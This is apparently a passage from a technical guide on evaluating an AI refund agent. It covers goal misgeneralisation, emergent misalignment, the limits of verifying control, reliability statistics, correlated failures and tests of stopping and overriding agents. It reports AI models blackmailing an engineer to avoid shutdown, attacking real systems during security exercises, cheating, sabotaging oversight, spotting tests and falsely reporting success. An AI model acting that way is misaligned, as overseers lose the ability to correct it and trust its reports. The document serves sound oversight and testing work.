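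A treatment's "preference gap" is how much higher the AI expects its success rate to be than the other treatment's. An observer can work out the smallest possible gap for each treatment. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who are already at level 1, so the AI's model must match the record for them, in which treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at level 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 then succeeds with 40% of all patients and treatment 0 with 80%, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it succeeds with 20% of all patients and treatment 1 with 100%, a gap of −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's smallest gap is above zero, so neither can be ruled out.

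In this simple case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the calculation is

$$\text{smallest gap}=s(a-b)-(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the share of patients who already had the fixed value, and $a$ and $b$ are the success rates of the two treatments among them. If more than two thirds of the patients had been at level 1 all along, the smallest gap for treatment 1 would have been positive, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. A record is therefore informative about a new setting to the extent that the new setting was already common in it.

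Theorem 1 is the general version, for a change that fixes some variables at known values. Its condition is necessary and sufficient. Whenever the condition fails, there are two world models that fit the record but imply different best decisions, so further analysis of the same record can't determine which decision is best.

### Several settings, vague changes and a proxy goal

Observing the agent in more settings helps. Under Theorem 2, the observer can combine records from settings in which someone had already fixed some of the variables, and use whichever records give the tightest limits. Suppose the shop plans to make both photographs and order numbers compulsory. At present 40% of claims have a photograph and 80% have an order number, so if the two are independent, 32% have both. On those claims, one method of handling the case succeeds 50 percentage points more often than another. The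 smallest possible gap between the two methods under the planned rule is $0.32\times0.5-0.68=-0.52$, so the shop can't rule out either one. The shop then runs a trial in which only photographs are compulsory, and 80% of claims have both. If the 50-point advantage holds, the smallest possible gap becomes $0.8\times0.5-0.2=0.2$, and the shop can rule out the worse method. The agent must also be grounded in the trial setting, so records of a confused agent there can't be used.

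Theorem 3 covers an unspecified change. If the observer and the medical AI know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the smallest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the record contains, so even a year of perfect work rules nothing out.

Knowing the new mix of cases can tighten the limits on the gap (Theorem 4). In Bellot and colleagues' example, the medical AI is moved to older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, compared with 40% before. The lower limit on the gap is then −0.55 for treatment 1 but still −1 for treatment 0. These aren't the tightest possible limits, so the AI may be more predictable than they imply.

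The limits so far assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. They widen if the AI has instead learned a proxy, its own notion of health. Suppose the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time when the real marker shows that a patient is healthy. The smallest possible gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both are −1. Even if the AI's notion always agreed when the marker showed a healthy patient, the smallest possible gap for treatment 1 would still be −0.6, because the AI might also count sick patients as healthy. A refund agent that aims to stop complaints has the same problem, because customers who give up also stop complaining.

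These limits may overstate the problem in practice, because they cover every world model that fits the record, however odd, and attach no probabilities to them. A doctor might find model A far more plausible than model B, and an engineer who knows how an agent was trained can often make a reasonable prediction. In other ways the theorems understate the difficulty. Real records are finite and rarely show what would have happened if the agent had decided differently. Real agents also make random errors, so they don't always choose the option that is best according to their models. The assumption that agents have world models has some support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) links higher success rates and longer-term goals to more detailed models, though its theorem establishes almost nothing about agents that pursue only immediate results.

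The shop can also rehearse the new setting with a copy of the agent, which the observer in the theorems cannot do.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal in games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but generally ran past the coin to the end.

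*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, which trained on 100,000 different levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but probably mostly by accident, since a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. An assessor who looked only at the trained agent's score might have concluded that it was trying to get the coin but often failed.

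Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied in many ways, but not in a way that separated "get the coin" from "go right". A little variation isn't always enough, though. When they trained agents to find cheese somewhere in a region around the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

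The reward in these games was correct, so better rewards wouldn't have prevented the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert guide to follow. They then swapped in a guide that took the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties and would have scored better by standing still.

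Language models can make the same mistake from a few examples. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it replied "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent both with asking only for values it needed and with always asking a question before answering.

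These agents are old, and the researchers created most of the misleading coincidences on purpose, but a shop's data will contain such coincidences naturally. The agent can also create new conditions through its own work. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent learned to chop down trees so efficiently that it destroyed almost the whole forest, a situation it had never encountered when it was less skilled. Similarly, a refund agent that reliably paid claims with photographs might teach customers to send photographs.

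### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a general model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced this and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The researchers tested each model with 44 unrelated questions. Models trained to give wrong advice in any of the fields showed the broad effect, while those trained to give correct advice didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained to give bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.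 Subtle errors, which are easy to miss when skimming training data, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

A quarter of the examples had to be bad to cause mild effects with health advice, whereas with code it took three quarters. The damage was also easy to undo, as 120 examples of secure code cut the malicious answers to 0.1%.

Other teams' results vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models whose fine-tuning data was half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one showed a significant broad effect, at 18%. A shop that fine-tunes its agent on old emails in which staff misled customers about their rights might therefore get a dishonest agent or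 a normal one, so it can't safely assume that the change will stay within refunds.

The choice of test questions also matters. Wang and colleagues trained another model in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tasks. It gave no malicious answers to the 44 standard questions, so an assessor who relied on them would have passed it, even though it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

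Looking inside the model may give earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern they called a "toxic persona", which became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. At that level, the model's answers to the test questions still showed no problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the broad effect was uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on them afterwards. Both teams were studying a failure they already knew about, and it is much less clear whether such methods would reveal an unknown one.

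### Teaching the reasons

If a record of good behaviour fits several goals, developers could try to teach the agent which goal explains it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a small Llama model. They trained one copy on documents that attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of these preferences. The examples alone couldn't show which copy was which, but afterwards the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

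The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues gave models the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents that explained principles, and then on examples, cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left it at 48% and 14%. For the second model, the advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used far more examples, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

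*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work at Anthropic. In earlier tests using fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mostly blame gaps in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and had worked well enough for chat but not for agents using tools.

The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI always resisted temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data, which looked quite different from the tests, consisted of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85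 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

Training on test-like scenarios improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits. Such training makes the test less useful for spotting a bad agent. An assessor should therefore ask what the agent trained on, and keep some tests that are unlike anything in that training.

These results are encouraging, but the developers chose the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour may remain in situations they haven't tested. Anthropic has used their methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. Later Claude models nevertheless attacked real systems during security exercises, according to Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Audits before release had given no warning of such serious misconduct.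 Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

### Does mathematics rule out control?

Some writers argue that no amount of testing or training could guarantee full control. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability plus total compliance with safety requirements, and calls it unattainable, partly because of limits on what computers can calculate.

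The best-known of these limits is Rice's theorem of 1953. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit."

For any program X, someone could build an agent that responds to every message by running X to the end and then paying out a million pounds. This agent breaks its refund limit if and only if X finishes. A perfect checker of refund agents could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which works the same way.

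The theorem is correct, but it applies to a checker that must handle every possible agent. The shop has only one agent, which it was free to choose. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a particular program can still be proved safe, and that engineers already write verified software. A checker may also return "don't know", and the shop can reject any program that gets this result. The shop will sometimes reject a safe program this way, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

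Better still, the shop's engineers can prove that the payment software, a much simpler program than the agent, never refunds more than the price of the order. The proof holds even for the million-pound agent from the discussion of Rice's theorem. It depends on the proof-checking program being sound, and it covers only what it states. If someone enters the wrong price in the database, the customer may get too much money even though the proof is correct.

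Restricting the agent can also make exact evaluation possible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that this is the case for some systems with inputs of fixed length. In principle someone could try every input. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs, so the amount of computation makes this hopeless in practice, even though the problem is decidable. The restriction doesn't hold for an agent that can write programs and keep unlimited notes, unless the shop limits its steps and memory. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that nobody can check an arbitrary model, and proposes building guarantees into the design, including one that the system always stops. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't prevent an agent from paying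 the wrong person before it stops.

Yampolskiy and Haider are probably right that nobody will have full control of an advanced AI. But nobody has full control of a police dog either, and a requirement can be set well short of that. The harder problem for the shop is that "pay customers what they are owed" is too vague to prove anything about, so for that part of the job the shop has to rely on evidence from behaviour, with all the limits that Bellot and colleagues describe.

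### Drawing up the operating conditions

The operating conditions should therefore describe what the evidence covers, including how the cases arose. An invented extract for the refund agent follows.

| Feature | What the evidence covers | What the shop approves |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Customers chose whether to send one | Voluntary photographs; a compulsory rule needs a trial first |
| Order value | Orders up to 200 pounds | Orders up to 200 pounds |
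| Language | English, plus 40 messages in Welsh | English only |
| Reason for return | Faults, wrong size, late delivery | These three; product recalls go to staff |
| Tools | Order records and the list of debts to customers | These two, with no internet access |

The first line is the easiest to forget. After the rule changes, each claim with a photograph will look just like thousands the agent has already handled, so a filter for unusual messages won't catch the difference. Someone has to tell the assessor that the rule is changing. "Customers similar to last year's" would be a useless condition because it doesn't specify what may change or by how much.

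Where possible, software outside the agent should check whether each case meets the approved conditions before the agent starts on it, and send those that don't to staff. The software should also enforce the conditions, since telling Anthropic's models that they had no internet access didn't keep them offline. Payment limits should apply to every claim, in case the check misses one that falls outside the conditions.

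Before approval, the assessor should list the features that happened to occur together in the evidence, then test cases where they don't. For the refund agent, this means testing dishonest claims with convincing photographs and honest claims with no photographs. To find out whether the agent learned to pay what is owed or to stop complaints, the assessor also needs to include customers who are owed money but have stopped asking for it, and furious customers who are owed nothing. These cases may be rare in the shop's log, so a random sample of past claims could easily contain none. Varied practice helped pilots cope with surprises, and training on a few such cases may help the agent too, but the test set needs different ones.

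Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six features with three values each give 729 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen cases can cover all 135 pairs of values from different features, but Anthropic's incidents arose from more than two conditions at once. Approving the agent for fewer conditions may take less work. If the agent accepts only one of the three values for one feature, such as English for language, the number of combinations falls to 243.

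## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose the refund agent gets all 243 of those combinations right. Even if they were a random sample of the shop's cases, an agent that makes 24 mistakes a day would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right. Before the test starts, the tester has to work out how many error-free trials would make luck an implausible explanation.

### A test without failures

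If an agent fails in a share $p$ of cases, its chance of getting through one trial is $1-p$, and its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers commonly stop believing in luck when this chance falls below 5%, a standard that statisticians call 95% confidence. The highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean trials is then

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

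The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good above about 30 trials.

| Clean trials | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2.2 million | 1 in 730,000 |

Under the US Navy's older manual, ten finds out of ten are enough for a dog to pass. That result therefore shows only that the dog misses fewer than 26% of samples. An examiner needs 59 trials without a miss to show that it finds at least 95%. Showing that 99.8% of screened cases turn out right, as the shop requires, takes about 1,500 trials without an error.

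For harmful acts, such as paying someone who is owed nothing, the shop might set a limit of one in 10,000. At 2,000 cases a day, that limit allows about 73 harmful acts a year. To show that the rate is below the limit, the shop needs about 30,000 trials without a harmful act, or 15 days' worth of cases. To show that the agent commits fewer than one harmful act a year, it needs three years' worth of cases without one.

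The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

An agent that meets the shop's requirement can still fail the test. One that commits a harmful act in 1 of every 20,000 cases is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a harmful act. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore has to build an agent far safer than the shop requires.

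### What one failure does

If the tester sees exactly one failure, the calculation has to include every way of getting no failures or one:

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{4.7}{n}$$

| Failures seen | Highest compatible rate | After 30,000 trials | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 |
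| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6 in 10,000 | 77,500 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 30,000 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 47,400 gives an unreliable agent a second chance to pass. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the count starts again, because the repaired agent is a different agent.

### Where the assumptions break down

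This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will work, the agent doesn't change, and the judge recognises every failure. None of these assumptions is safe for an AI agent.

A tester who runs 30 claims a thousand times each gets 30,000 trials but learns little about a 31st claim. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models gave harmful answers to harmful requests, then had another model reword the requests. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was below one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A thousand runs of the original wording without a harmful answer would not have revealed that risk.

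Failures also cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic problems with varying names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look more than five times as reliable as it was.

Test cases often differ from real use in ways a model can detect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a GPT-5.2 model to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, trials without failures are little evidence of how it will behave in real use.

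The agent may change because its supplier updates the model or the shop edits its instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

At three minutes each, judging 30,000 cases would take staff 1,500 hours, so the tester will probably use another AI model as the judge. If that judge detects only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The agent's own reports are too unreliable to replace a judge. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models falsely reported success in an average of 27.4% of runs in an ordinary test world, and in 61.4% after the researchers added several hazards.

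### Copies that fail together

Fifty copies of the refund agent have the same weights, so a false claim that fools one will probably fool them all. Fifty police dogs are less likely to fail together, because they have different histories and a noise that frightens one may not bother another. A limit of 73 harmful acts a year is only an average, and all 73 could happen in one afternoon if a new trick spreads among dishonest customers.

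Driverless taxis have already had this problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 of them to fix their software after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). That was almost its entire American fleet. California later blocked Waymo's cars from its freeways after similar incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. For AI agents that work together, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence of shared failures in real use is still limited, so most of the figures come from experiments.

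Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Some of this overlap may arise because the second agent inherits bad work from the first. But switching the second agent to a different model reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model evidently contributes too.

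Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1% of claims, and the shop adds an equally reliable agent to review its decisions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one claim in 10,000, or one every five days. If their errors overlapped as much as in the Mistral experiment, both would be wrong on about 0.95% of claims, or 19 a day, and the reviewer would catch only about one wrong approval a day.

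Adding more copies hardly helps. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculate how many independent forecasters $N$ agents are worth if their errors have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

In their experiment, copies of a small Llama model answered questions with two options, and $\rho$ was about 0.7. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies could not raise that number above $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.4. Majority voting can correct an agent's random errors, but these copies mostly made the same errors. The models were small and the questions concerned common misconceptions, so $\rho$ may be lower for refund decisions.

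Buying the second agent from another company only partly solves the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that changing the vendor as well as the model brought no significant further reduction in shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

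Different versions can still be worth having. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the shop might gain more from rewriting an unclear returns policy than from buying a second model.

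### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a tester running one system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 systems running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

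Engineers also could not reach such rates by finding and fixing bugs until few remained. Butler and Finelli estimated from records of six real programs that finding the last bug that mattered would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Backup systems don't solve the problem, because testing can't show that they fail independently. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate that a three-version system fails at a rate of about three in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low.

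Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars, which would have to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. The refund agent is easier to test than either. Its cases are text, and copies of the agent can work through them in parallel, much faster than customers send them. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for a slow system if they can run it much faster than in real use. Thirty thousand trials are therefore realistic for the shop, and two million might be if it could afford to judge them, but a billion are not.

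### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test query. A single run only shows whether the model behaved badly that time. A tester can estimate the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour by running it repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its output. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the behaviour.

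The researchers found that the highest chance in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows. If $Q(n)$ is the chance for the riskiest query in $n$, then approximately

$$-\log_{10}Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They fit $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 refund claims leads to a harmful payment in one run in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so in one run in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$). The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, so on the curve each tenfold increase in the number of claims multiplies it by 0.75.

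| Claims | Exponent | Chance of harm for the riskiest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests for dangerous information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

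A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the shop would have to plan for 70 harmful payments a year if it forecast seven. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that queries in use would resemble those in the test. Most of their tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. Their tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent making payments.

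Later methods remove some of these limits. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of a model, sampled harmful answers from it, and corrected for how much more likely those answers were than in the original model. This let them estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested only single replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that works without the weights, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. But their prompts are artificial, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

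Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took the most direct approach, giving an unreleased model the openings of real conversations with its predecessor and counting how often its next reply was bad. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, though it usually did better where they had changed by half or more.

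The shop could replay last month's claims in the same way if it also recreated the orders and payments as they were at the time. But a replay with too few trials can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Deliberately hard cases

A tester who chooses difficult cases will find failures faster. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs in the ordinary test world and 20% of runs in the world with several hazards. A tester would need 199 runs in the ordinary world for a 95% chance of seeing such damage at least once, but only 14 in the hazardous world.

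To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from tests on hard cases, the tester has to weight the results by how often those cases occur. Suppose one claim in 1,000 comes with a forged receipt, and the agent pays 10% of these. If it makes no other harmful payments, its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who tries 500 forged receipts will see about 50 failures and can estimate the overall rate to within roughly 13%. A random sample would need about 560,000 claims for the same precision. Kim and colleagues automated the search for failure-prone cases in their arithmetic problems, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

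Testing on hard cases saves trials only if the testers know where the failures are. Hard cases are therefore much better for showing that an agent is bad than for showing that it is good. Testing an agent on 500 forged receipts gives no information about the other 999 claims in every 1,000, and showing that those are safe still takes about 30,000 ordinary trials.

### Limits outside the agent

The shop can also reduce the reliability it has to prove by limiting the size of refunds. If its payment software refuses refunds over 200 pounds, 73 harmful payments a year cost at most 14,600 pounds, which the shop may decide to accept. If a single mistake could empty the account, an error rate of one in 10,000 would be far too high, and no affordable test could show a low enough rate. The payment limit doesn't fail in the same situations as the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from wrongly refusing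 refunds, so the shop still needs trials for that error.

### Staged release

Real customers provide trials from the actual conditions of use, so the shop could release the agent gradually and count its early work as evidence.

| Stage | Cases a day | Days | Clean cases by the end | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 54 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
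| 3 | 2,000 | Until renewal | | |

If the agent's true rate is at the limit when stage 1 ends, the shop should expect about 27 harmful payments in stage 2. Going straight to 2,000 cases a day would lead to about 108 in the same 54 days. Staff have to check every case that counts as a clean trial, because a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain. The shop should also choose the early customers at random. If it starts with small orders because they seem safer, its clean record will cover only small orders.

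The confidence that a clean record justifies depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list by a co-author of a reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose the agent either never makes harmful payments or makes them in an average of one in 1,000 cases. If the shop was 90% sure beforehand that the agent was safe, 3,000 clean cases raise that to over 99%. If it was only 10% sure, they raise it to 69%. The same 60 days of good work could therefore justify the next stage for an agent with strong earlier evidence, but not for one the shop had good reason to doubt.

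## Testing whether people can stop, correct and take over from an agent

The shop requires all payouts to end within four seconds of someone pressing stop. Before the agent deals with real customers, the shop can test this on a copy in a sandbox, with invented orders and a simulated bank. A tester learns very little from pressing stop once while the agent is reading an email, because stopping matters most when money is moving.

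### The procedure

The tester first stops the agent in each phase of a case: reading the message, looking up the order, deciding, recording the debt, sending the money and writing to the customer. Software should monitor the log and send the stop when the chosen phase begins, because random presses will rarely hit a short phase. If a case takes 43 seconds and the transfer takes half a second, only one random press in 86 will land on the transfer. ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough for testers to examine it, so the developer may have to slow the transfer down in the sandbox.

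The tester should run each stop test in two versions. In one, the payment software blocks payouts as it would in real use. In the other, the tester turns the block off and sends the agent only the command to stop. The second version is needed because the block would hold the money even if the agent ignored the command. The tester should also stop fifty copies of the agent at once, including a few that an engineer added after the manager signed in.

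Showing 95% reliability takes at least 59 stops without a failure in each phase, or 354 runs across the six phases. The runs need no staff, so the shop could do 3,000 in each phase and aim to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

In the next test, a manager changes the agent's instructions in the middle of a case. The agent is about to approve a 150-pound refund without a receipt when the manager writes that refunds over 100 pounds now need one. The tester counts the decisions still made under the old rule. The count should include decisions by other copies of the agent, by any second agent working on its behalf, and in cases that the agent resumes the next day, because the new instruction may not have reached them. The agent may also overcorrect and demand receipts for 20-pound refunds, so the test needs some cases that the change shouldn't affect.

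The tester then withdraws the agent's access to the payment account while a payment is ready to go. Many systems give software a temporary pass that works until it expires, so a withdrawal at 3:00 may not take effect until 3:15. If the payment is refused, the agent should report the problem and pass the case to staff. If the agent issues a voucher instead, it still has a permission that the shop forgot to withdraw.

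In the handover test, a staff member takes over a half-finished case. The tester should time how long that person takes to make a correct decision, because someone can click "accept" in a second without understanding the case. The tester also plants errors in some of the agent's summaries, such as a wrong delivery date, to see whether staff check the summaries against the order.

Finally, the tester checks that the agent has returned to a safe state. If a system fails to reach the state the controller asked for, ISO/IEC allow it to return to its previous state and then retry or stay there. That is sensible for most software, but the refund agent would go back to paying customers. The shop's requirement should therefore specify that a failed stop ends with payments blocked, and the tester should cause such failures by cutting connections and overloading the database. The tester should also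 restart the agent, because it may pay customers whom staff paid while it was stopped.

| Test | Success | Delay | Damage left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in each phase | Payouts end within the limit | From the press to the last payout | Money paid after the press |
| Change of instruction | Later decisions follow the new rule, and unrelated ones don't change | Time and number of decisions until the old rule is out of use | Customers who got the wrong decision |
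| Withdrawal of a permission | The bank refuses every later request | From the withdrawal to the last accepted request | Vouchers or credits issued instead |
| Handover to a person | The person decides the case correctly | From the alert to the correct decision | Errors copied from the agent's summary |
| Return to a safe state | No payment is under way, and staff have every unfinished case | From the stop to that state | Missing or double payments; hours of staff work |

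ISO/IEC divide controllability tests into functional and non-functional tests. In software engineering generally, a functional test checks whether a feature does what it should, and a non-functional test measures how well, for example how fast and at what cost. The "success" column is mainly functional and the other two are mainly non-functional. The four-second limit belongs to both, since a stop that always works but takes 20 seconds is no use to this shop. Testers should report the slowest stop as well as the average. If 99 stops take two seconds each and one takes two minutes, the average is 3.2 seconds, which is within the limit.

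### How long people take to respond

The four seconds begin when somebody presses the button, so they don't include the time that person took to respond. Researchers have studied this human delay most thoroughly in partly automated cars, which drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. The main meta-analysis, by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), covers 129 studies. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a phone or other device, and when a sound or vibration accompanied the visual alert.

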